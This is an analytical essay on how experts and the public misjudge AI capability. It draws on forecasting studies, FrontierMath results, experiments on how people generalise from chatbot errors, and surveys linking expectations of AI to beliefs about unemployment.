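The clearest evidence that experts underrate AI comes from forecasts, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. One question was when an LLM would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

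Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey and before the study came out.

The forecasters were wrong by more than five years, and they probably underestimated existing models as well as the pace of improvement. If a model was months away from matching the virologists, the models available during the survey may already have been close, though most participants evidently didn't think so.

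However, the superforecasters, who were mostly generalists, also expected a long wait, so the error can't be explained by something specific to biologists, such as pride in their own skills. Both groups may have lacked recent experience with the best models, or assumed that a test that was hard for specialists would stay hard for AI.

### How long did mathematicians think their problems would last?

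In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems written by mathematicians. The best models solved about 2%. Fields Medal winner Terence Tao reviewed some of the problems. Creative Collaboration's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike* (2024) quotes his view that, in the near term, solving them without a real expert would probably take something like a graduate student in a related field, working with AI and algebra software. AI World quotes his prediction that the problems would "resist AIs for several years". It also quotes UCLA mathematician Igor Pak, who thought some would be solved within five or ten years and others might take fifty.

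Yang-Hui He later helped write an even harder set. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), he recalls a feeling at the launch that the benchmark would be safe for years and that models would not score above 5%. Within months, they were scoring 10 to 25%.

Epoch AI then commissioned the harder set, Tier 4, from professors and postdocs. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's description of the 50 problems as short research projects, some of which might remain "unsolved by AI for decades".

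| Date | Best score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Close to 0% |
| October 2025 | About 10% |
| Early 2026 | 38% |
| May 2026 | 48% |
| Summer 2026 | About 90% |

The first two scores and the last are He's figures. The 38% is from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. *AI co-mathematician* reports the 48% for its own system, which had no limit on computation.

The final jump is somewhat hard to interpret because models may have lost marks for correct answers before the benchmark was updated in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, correcting 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removing 7. But the rise from almost nothing to 48% came before the update and took about a year.

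OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro's Tier 4 results show no sign that this access helped. The model solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, though with so few problems, the difference could be chance.

AI then began to solve problems that no mathematician had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the result, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to turn around. The model found the proof on 18 October, and a day later OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

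Mathematicians had expected AI to take longer to do this kind of work. In interviews with Epoch AI around the time FrontierMath launched, Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake humans at research in about ten years.

Neither forecast has strictly failed. The period Tao's forecast covers isn't over. Both men were also talking about replacing human researchers, and people still choose most of the problems AI solves. The FrontierMath prediction is easier to judge, and "several years" was too long for most of the problems, even allowing for the errors in the benchmark.

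In He's account, opinions changed quickly. Over lunches in Oxford, Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, used to answer He's enthusiasm about AI with calm counterexamples. Shortly after OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems on 6 October 2026, Wiles told him, "I think I have chosen a good time to retire."

### Why did they get the pace wrong?

The mathematicians who spoke to Epoch AI had sensible reasons for caution. Tao said an AI working on a specialised area might have only a dozen relevant papers to learn from. He also thought current models were bad at learning from a failed attempt, and mathematicians rarely publish their failures.

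Epoch AI's write-up mentions that reinforcement learning could get round this by improving a model's chains of reasoning, a possibility none of the interviewees had raised. He lists reinforcement learning with checkable rewards among the main reasons for the progress of 2026. A model trained this way can learn from its own failed attempts, so it depends less on published ones. The mathematicians knew what made research hard for people, but predicting AI's progress also required knowing how AI companies might train their models.

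Experts can also overestimate how hard a problem is. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that once a problem gets a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it. The problem might then stay open for decades partly because few people are trying to solve it, and an AI given the problem may find an easy solution.

But people who follow AI closely were surprised too. In February 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. That spring, Skuse reported in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that FrontierMath's makers expected models to reach the top of the benchmark in the next year or two. Models did so on Tier 4 in a few months. Mathematicians clearly underrated the pace, but these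 examples don't show that they underrated it more than other people.

### Did they also underrate the AI they had?

Experts have sometimes underrated AI in their own field. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof helped achieve a silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, told Epoch AI that AlphaProof's abilities were "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

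A later case is less clear. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites a December 2025 interview in which the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. A month earlier, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had published results from AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system. AlphaEvolve had slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have matched any one of these improvements in a few months, but his team took only a day or two for each, without being experts in many of the areas.

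Duminil-Copin's remark looks too pessimistic about AI in mathematics generally. It could have been true of his own work, since AlphaEvolve suits problems where a computer can score each attempt, and many research problems don't allow that.

Experts' doubts have also been correct. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of Erdős's problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in print. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI model did disprove one of Erdős's conjectures seven months later, and that Bloom was among the mathematicians who verified the result. A general tendency to doubt AI or to believe in it would not explain why he rejected the false claim and accepted the true one.

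### When have experts expected too much?

Virologists have also overrated AI. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs from mid-2025. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

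| Novices who complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecast for people with LLMs was nearly eight times the actual figure, but they were also far too optimistic about people without LLMs. The gap between their two forecasts was 10 percentage points, compared with 8 for the superforecasters, so the two groups seem to have expected about the same benefit from AI. The virologists' extra error came mainly from overestimating what novices could do, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

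The differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, and with only 17 virologists they could easily be noise. The overall result is firmer. Most forecasters expected LLMs to help, but the trial found no significant benefit.

Experts in closely related fields therefore expected too little of AI on a written test and too much of it in a laboratory. Both mistakes are understandable if answering questions on paper is a smaller part of the job than it looks. The novices in the laboratory had to handle equipment, unlike the LLM that matched virologists on a test. The experienced developers in METR's 2025 trial were also too optimistic, thinking AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

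### What does a test leave out?

An expert who dismisses a high score may have a fair point about the test. Every FrontierMath problem has a single exact answer that a computer can mark, so a model doesn't have to supply a proof. One conclusion drawn from the Tier 4 scores, that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time, seems too strong because the test problems had to have checkable answers that someone already knew.

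Scores are much lower on problems that nobody has solved. By autumn 2026, AI had solved five of the 49 open problems in a newer FrontierMath collection alone and another five with human mathematicians. The papers that OpenAI released on 6 October covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model, or about 9%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Within days it had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

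A 9% success rate on thousands of open problems would be astonishing for any human mathematician, so it would be odd to use it as evidence that AI is weak. But it does show that a 90% score on one set of research problems doesn't mean AI can solve 90% of the problems mathematicians care about.

Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, explain why a result matters and help others to use it, and neither kind of test measures this work. He reports that AI had not yet raised a major new conjecture without human guidance, though he is neutral about whether it could. *From Solvers to Research* describes Tao's concern that AI may produce proofs faster than people can check, explain and absorb them. A mathematician who says that AI can't do her job could therefore be right even if it outscores her on every benchmark.

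This defence has limits. If an expert names a task that AI can't do, then decides after AI does it that the task was never central to the job, no result could change her mind. To use the argument fairly, she has to say in advance which parts of the job matter and what would show that an AI can do them.

### Are professionals protecting their jobs?

People often suspect that experts play down AI because it threatens their income or status. Similar stories predate LLMs. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl reported that simple formulas predicted outcomes better than clinicians did. Logg and colleagues quote Daniel Kahneman's account of clinical psychologists responding with "hostility and disbelief", but treat such stories as anecdotes that became received wisdom.

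In their own experiment, professionals discounted human advice as well as the algorithm's. If they had been guarding their jobs against machines, they would have had a reason to reject the algorithm's advice in particular. Logg and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did. Both results suggest instead that experts trust their own judgement too much, whoever is advising them.

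People with no profession to protect do the same to a lesser degree. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, lay participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose a statistical model's estimate over another participant's, while 66% chose it over their own.

The writers who questioned their own criteria after learning that they had preferred AI passages are perhaps the best evidence that experts have a protective motive for underrating AI. But some of these writers may have sincerely believed that good writing depends on a human author's intentions and never had to say so before. The developers in METR's trial are evidence against a general motive of this kind, because they overrated AI.

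Most scientists who use AI don't seem to underrate it. In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, published in November 2026, 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their own field. The survey covered scientists who use ChatGPT, though, and those who feel most threatened by AI may not use it.

A better test would be to tell a random half of a group of professionals that their employer planned to use an AI system to replace staff, then ask the whole group to grade the same work by that system. If the half who were told gave lower marks, the threat would be the likely reason.

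In August 2026, OpenAI announced a result on a problem that Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. The problem had led to some of his proudest work, so he had as much reason as anyone to play down an AI's achievement. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) admits to complicated feelings, but his first word on the subject is "Wow". The new results impressed him more than an AI's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra that he had not heard of until then, because they were in his own field and he knew how much they mattered.

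## Can people judge AI outside their own field?

Henry Yuen could tell how much OpenAI's result mattered because he had worked on the problem. But people also use AI for many things they know little about, and its record in their own field may then be the best evidence they have. A popular idea is that people ignore that record when they judge AI outside their field.

The idea comes from a speech about the news media by the novelist Michael Crichton (2002). He described a reader who reads a newspaper article on a subject she knows well and finds it full of mistakes, some so bad that they reverse cause and effect. She then turns the page and believes the foreign news. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it. He contrasted it with a legal doctrine under which a witness who lies about one thing loses credibility on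 everything.

Crichton offered no evidence and had told his audience to expect only "bald assertions". In *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a biomedical researcher doubts that good newspapers make so many mistakes on experts' subjects. The post cites a 2004 study in which most newspaper articles accurately conveyed the scientific papers they covered. In a less favourable 2015 study, scientists found most kinds of inaccuracy in 30 to 35% of articles. The post also suggests that experts enjoy catching journalists out and treat small slips as proof that the writer understood nothing. An expert who judged a chatbot this way would have a high false alarm rate, so her low opinion of it would be a poor guide to its accuracy on any subject.

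### Has anyone tested the effect with chatbots?

Nielsen, in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, rewrites Crichton's description for a user who finds several errors in one AI answer, opens a new chat and believes the next. Spelled out, the claim about chatbots has four parts:

1. An expert notices that a chatbot makes many mistakes in her own field.
2. It makes about as many in fields she doesn't know.
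3. She nevertheless expects it to be more accurate in those fields.
4. She therefore relies on it too much there.

No published experiment seems to have tested all four in the same people, and the usual support is anecdotal. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, asked Claude to summarise a paper and read that poetry boosts memory by 27%. He knew this was false because he had written the paper, which was about poetry workshops on environmental change and had nothing to do with memory. King (2025), in *AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect*, always has to correct AI drafts on subjects he knows well. But when an AI recommended white rice flour for a gluten-free fish batter, he took its word for it. (The batter was crispy but a little bland.)

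Illingworth's story illustrates the first part of the claim. King's story is weak evidence for the rest, because it was reasonable for him to trust the AI about flour. A bad batter would do little harm, he would soon taste the result, and recommending a flour is probably easier than drafting an article that satisfies a specialist.

A proper test would have the same people judge the same model inside and outside their field, before and after they saw it make mistakes in their own. Researchers could ask tax lawyers and dietitians how often a chatbot would be right about tax and about nutrition. Half of them, chosen at random, would then check a set of its answers about their own field that contained many errors, and the other half would check a set with few. Everyone would then estimate its accuracy in both fields again and decide whether to rely on some new answers.

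Suppose the chatbot gets 60% of questions right in both fields, and the tax lawyers at first expect 85% in each. If they lower their estimate for tax to 60% after checking the bad answers but still expect 85% for nutrition, the result fits the claim. If their estimate for nutrition also falls, to 65%, the claim is mostly wrong. Testing the dietitians shows whether the same thing happens in reverse. Without them, the lawyers' high estimate for nutrition might only mean that people think the subject is easy for AI.

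The researchers could also remind some participants of the errors before the final questions. A reminder should help people with something like amnesia, who had forgotten the errors, but make little difference to people who remembered them and thought them irrelevant.

In the closest existing experiment, people carried some of their experience with AI on one task over to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 US adults used a simulated AI system for three tasks in random order. The system was right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and after each round participants saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right in the next.

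Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Some of this link could come from general optimism about AI, though the main analysis tried to allow for that. Within a task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have, given how strongly they held their starting beliefs. For example, someone who expects 80% accuracy as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers should lower her estimate by 8 points after one error. A typical participant would have lowered it by about 4.

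This is evidence against complete amnesia, but the experiment did not test domain expertise. All participants were also told which answers were wrong, whereas in ordinary use experts have to notice the errors themselves.

### When should a lesson carry over?

Biswas and colleagues count it as irrational to apply any lesson about the AI from one task to another, because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the participants could not know that the AI's accuracy at grammar did not predict its accuracy at travel planning. How far people should generalize from one task to another depends on how strongly the AI's abilities in different fields are correlated.

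Suppose an expert thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be strong in her field (right 90% of the time) or weak (right 60% of the time). She therefore expects 75% accuracy. She checks five answers and finds two wrong, which is nearly five times as likely if the chatbot is weak:

(0.6³ × 0.4²) / (0.9³ × 0.1²) ≈ 4.7

She should now be about 83% sure that the chatbot is weak in her field. If weakness in one field means weakness in all of them, she should expect only 65% accuracy in other fields. If its strength in each field is independent, she should still expect 75% there, and Crichton's advice to discount everything would make her trust it too little.

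Real chatbots fall between these extremes. A better model tends to be better at many things, but progress has been uneven, as Karpathy argued about programming and writing. Experts may also ask harder questions in their own field than outside it. If so, they could be right to expect fewer errors on unfamiliar subjects, even from a chatbot that is equally good at every subject.

People can also be wrong to assume that a model that succeeds at one task will succeed at another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of two models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might sensibly give the first model only arithmetic but conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If she gives the second model 100 questions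 of each kind, it will get 200 of the 300 right, while the first will get all 100 of its arithmetic questions right. The second model is better, but she gets a higher share of wrong answers from it because she has misjudged what it can do.

### How do people generalise in practice?

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of people generalising about an unnamed LLM. Participants estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of test, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles.

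For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so Vafa and colleagues focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They trained a small language model to predict when this would happen. The model predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate for another question, and a 32% chance for a right answer. A mistake in chemistry was likely to affect expectations about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom did not affect expectations about arithmetic.

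The experts in Crichton's story may therefore not have forgotten anything. If a historian sees a chatbot get a treaty wrong and thinks the error has no bearing on its answers about cooking, she is reasoning as most people in the study did about unrelated questions.

Vafa and colleagues also used their predictions to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight LLMs. Expectations matched GPT-4 best when missed opportunities and mistakes mattered equally, but worst when mistakes mattered 99 times as much. The researchers take this as a sign that capable models can inspire false confidence. But the effect is small, since scores in the second case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. These scores imply that people would have been a little over 60% confident in wrong answers from either GPT-4 or the much weaker Alpaca.

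People seem to generalise too much about AI when they have more evidence than a single answer. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how well either an AI or another person had done on them. The researchers chose AI systems and people with similar scores on each topic, but participants expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others much more than they expected this of a person. Participants who received the actual scores throughout the experiment also made this mistake.

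Participants also overrated the AI in general. Without feedback, they expected it to answer 3 more of the 12 questions correctly than they had, but expected another person to answer only 0.8 more. Feedback reduced this bias, but after 15 rounds of scores, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

These results are consistent if people usually treat one answer as irrelevant to other subjects but form a general impression from a run of answers. That impression may also spread to other systems. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports a similar effect in moral judgements, where one AI's harmful behaviour lowered people's opinion of AI systems in general.

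### Do people expect AI to find the same things hard?

People also judge which tasks an AI can do by how hard the tasks are for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it did no better on problems that people found easy than on hard ones.

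The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict a random person's. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 points higher, participants' expectations fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, though ChatGPT's actual performance hardly changed. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

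In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to ChatGPT or to a human, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. ChatGPT got 66% of both the easy and the hard problems right, while humans got 78% of the easy ones right and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to give ChatGPT only the hard problems, which would produce 72% right answers, compared with 66% for giving it everything.

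| Final choice | AI presented as human-like | AI presented as a "black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems only (best) | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |

The human-like version had a name, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Most people in both groups chose well, but a third of those who saw the human-like version gave it every problem, apparently because they assumed that anything good at hard problems must also be good at easy ones.

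The opposite mistake is to reject a good system over a silly error. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot that usually gives good ones. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. A reply about where to install the seat is an understandable error, while one about brands of baby food is a strange error. Of the participants who saw strange errors, 39% chose to receive a link to Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. The shares who went on to use it were 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively.

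An expert could underestimate or overestimate AI in fields other than her own. If a chatbot fails at something her first-year students can do, she may assume it is useless for everything else, and if it solves a problem that took her a week, she may trust it with simple tasks where it is unreliable. Nobody seems to have tested this with experts. The maths results also come from an old model, and newer ones would make far fewer mistakes on school problems. The way people generalise may have changed less than the models have, but confirming that would also take newer evidence.

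Human behaviour is a poor guide to AI behaviour even when task difficulty is not involved. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than they predicted a generative AI's.

### Can AI experience make up for missing domain expertise?

A person who can't check the subject matter might still know how chatbots tend to fail. Illingworth's defence is to ask for the original source every time, which he says takes about two minutes. Someone who had never heard of his paper could open it and see that the 27% figure isn't there. Checks like this need some AI experience but little domain expertise, and they catch only some kinds of error.

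The evidence does not show that AI experience makes people better judges overall. Daniela da Silva Fernandes, Robin Welsch and their colleagues gave about 500 people logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test and let half of them use ChatGPT. The researchers then asked participants how well they had done and offered extra pay for accurate answers. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, ChatGPT users did better on the problems but consistently overestimated their performance, and those with more AI literacy overestimated it more.

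The participants were judging their own scores, not ChatGPT's. But most of them rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and they often just copied in the problem and accepted the answer, so judging their own score was nearly the same as judging how often ChatGPT was right. It is less clear why participants with higher AI literacy were more overconfident. Welsch suggests that such literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well.

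Other studies have mixed findings on whether people who know more about AI think better of it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across several studies that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to using AI. They attribute this to a sense of magic, since AI inspires more awe in people who don't know how it works. The difference was in willingness to use AI and did not come from a belief that AI was more capable. Biswas and colleagues measured perceived capability and found that people with higher AI literacy expected slightly more accurate answers before seeing any.

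AI experience can mean using AI or having technical knowledge of it. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, who rated their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5.

| Students | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT more than once a week | 3.43 |
| Use it once a week or less | 2.85 |
| Say they understand how LLMs work | 3.06 |
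| Say they don't, or are unsure | 3.35 |

Students who used ChatGPT often trusted it more, while those with a better understanding of it trusted it less, though the second difference was only just statistically significant. Computer science students' trust did not differ significantly from that of other students. The survey can't show which students were right, or whether using ChatGPT increases trust, since people who already trust it are likely to use it more.

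The relationship may also not be linear. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries completed an identification task in a national security setting with help from either an AI or a human. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was greatest among people who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew the most.

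A curve like this could make smaller studies appear to contradict each other. In a made-up example, people follow wrong AI advice 20% of the time if they know nothing about AI, 35% if they know a little and 25% if they know a lot. A study comparing the first two groups would suggest that knowledge makes people more likely to follow wrong advice, while a study comparing the last two would suggest that it makes them less likely to. The studies above also measured different things, so the curve is only one possible explanation for their different results.

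Even people with the most AI experience may not be good judges of an answer's content. Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public on a task the researchers chose, and did not test AI specialists on questions about medicine or law. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had 20 hours of AI training.

### Why did Hinton misjudge radiology?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who was a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI but not a radiologist, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

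That advice turned out to be bad. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, blames the error on Hinton's lack of domain expertise. If Hinton had asked what radiologists do, Cantrill argues, he would have learned that they do much more than interpret images. Cantrill overstates the forecast by describing it as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021, but he gives a good explanation for Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists.

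An AI could become very good at reading images without putting radiologists out of work. Suppose that reading takes up 60% of radiologists' time and AI takes over two-thirds of it. Each scan then takes 40% less of a radiologist's time. If faster and cheaper results lead doctors to order two-thirds more scans, hospitals will need as many radiologists as before. To predict this, a forecaster has to know how radiologists spend their day and how many more scans doctors would order, as well as how fast AI will improve.

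Hinton was also wrong about the timing of AI's progress at reading images, which was much closer to his own subject, and a lack of domain expertise does not explain that mistake as easily. Radiology is also only one case, and it is famous because the forecast failed. The mathematicians who expected FrontierMath to remain too hard for AI for years knew their field thoroughly and made the opposite mistake of underestimating AI.

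## How do these differences affect what the public believes about AI risk?

How capable people think AI is can affect how dangerous they think it is, but not always in the same direction. A tax adviser who keeps finding mistakes in a chatbot's answers may worry that it will mislead her clients, yet see no threat to her job. A client who finds no mistakes may think the advice is safe and expect tax advisers to be out of work soon. Other people who think AI is very capable may expect it to cure diseases, or fear that humans will lose control of it.

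Better AI doesn't guarantee less harm from bad advice, because people may rely more on a system they think is good. If a weak chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and people act on a random fifth of its answers, they will act on about 4 wrong ones. If a stronger chatbot gets 5 wrong but people act on 95% of its answers, they will act on nearly 5 wrong ones.

People's fears can also depend on what they expect AI to do later, so being disappointed by AI today is consistent with fearing it. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a technology that disappoints people in daily use but frightens them because of where it is heading.

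### What do Anthropic's staff expect that the public doesn't?

In August 2026, Anthropic asked the US public and its own employees mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults who had signed up for online panels and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees, from every department, and did not weight their answers.

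*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, says respondents were asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents were to consider only what was technically possible, whether or not anyone would use AI for it. They were also asked what share of their own working time AI could cover. Half of the public sample answered this for 2027 and half for 2030, while all the staff answered for 2030.

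| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

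According to Park, the two groups had similar opinions of what AI could already do. Their disagreement about capability was therefore mostly about the future, and a difference in how well they spot today's errors would not easily explain it.

Answers to the questions about people's own work are also hard to compare, because jobs differ. A nurse and a programmer could agree completely about AI and still give very different answers. Zhou (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its repository, so many of the staff were predicting something close to their present experience. They also see far more of AI than most people do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents in the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

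The question about a Nobel-level discovery is a fairer comparison because everyone was predicting the same thing. But Anthropic surveyed its own employees, and people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to work there. Staff could also skip a question, but only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% of the public did so, depending on the question, and the percentages exclude them. Counting them as not expecting a discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34% and slightly widen the gap.

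The staff may well be right about this, given results such as OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The public may also be moving towards the staff's view. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, 44% of US adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

### Do people who expect more from AI also expect more unemployment?

In Anthropic's samples of staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues found that this link was very similar in both groups. They conclude that the two groups probably have similar theories of the labour market, and that they differ mainly in their experience of what AI can do.

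This is some of the best evidence that perceived capability affects beliefs about risk, but it is only a correlation. People who already feel insecure at work may pay more attention to what AI can do, and some respondents may give high numbers to any question that asks for a percentage. Expecting unemployment is also different from fearing it, since someone may expect others to lose their jobs but feel sure of keeping her own.

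People who expect more of AI also give answers that imply faster economic growth. Anthropic's researchers put each person's answers into an economic model to calculate the US growth they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. At those rates, the economy would double in about 13 years and a little over 4 years, respectively. The model produced these figures, and respondents might not have predicted such growth themselves.

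Many Americans expect growth and job losses together. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October poll of more than 7,300 adults by the research company CivicScience. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by about 30 points on whether it would create more jobs. These people seem to accept that AI will be powerful enough to matter, but they doubt that workers will benefit.

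### Are AI experts more worried about jobs than the public?

In a survey from the second half of 2024, AI experts were less afraid for jobs than the US public, which suggests that belief in strong AI does not always lead to fear for jobs. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, and reported the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The experts had written papers for or presented at AI conferences, so they had AI experience but not necessarily expertise in medicine, driving or any other job that AI might affect.

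| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI would drive people around better than a human driver | 19% | 51% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs for truck drivers within 20 years | 33% | 62% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs overall within 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
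| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The experts thought more highly of AI drivers than the public did and, consistent with that, were nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. But they were much less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs overall. The public was also more likely to predict job losses among musicians, although only 14% of the public and 16% of the experts thought AI would write better songs than professional songwriters.

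These answers make sense if people judge which jobs are at risk by what they think AI can do, but use something else to judge whether displaced workers will find new jobs. An expert who expects self-driving trucks may also expect AI to create work elsewhere. The public may assume that employers will cut jobs even where AI does them badly.

Anthropic's staff, by contrast, seem to expect more unemployment than the public. DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), an AI-written news brief, puts the staff's forecast for US unemployment in 2030 at more than 12% and the public's at 8%. This doesn't contradict Pew's results, because the two surveys were taken two years apart and asked about different periods, and many of Pew's experts worked at universities and may differ greatly from Anthropic's staff. Pew's experts may expect fewer job losses than the public because they are more optimistic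 about the economy, but the link that Anthropic found within each group could also hold among them.

Among the experts, 76% thought the increased use of AI was more likely to benefit them personally than to harm them, compared with 24% of the public. People with careers in AI could reasonably expect to gain from it, and that may lead them to judge its effects on everyone else too favorably.

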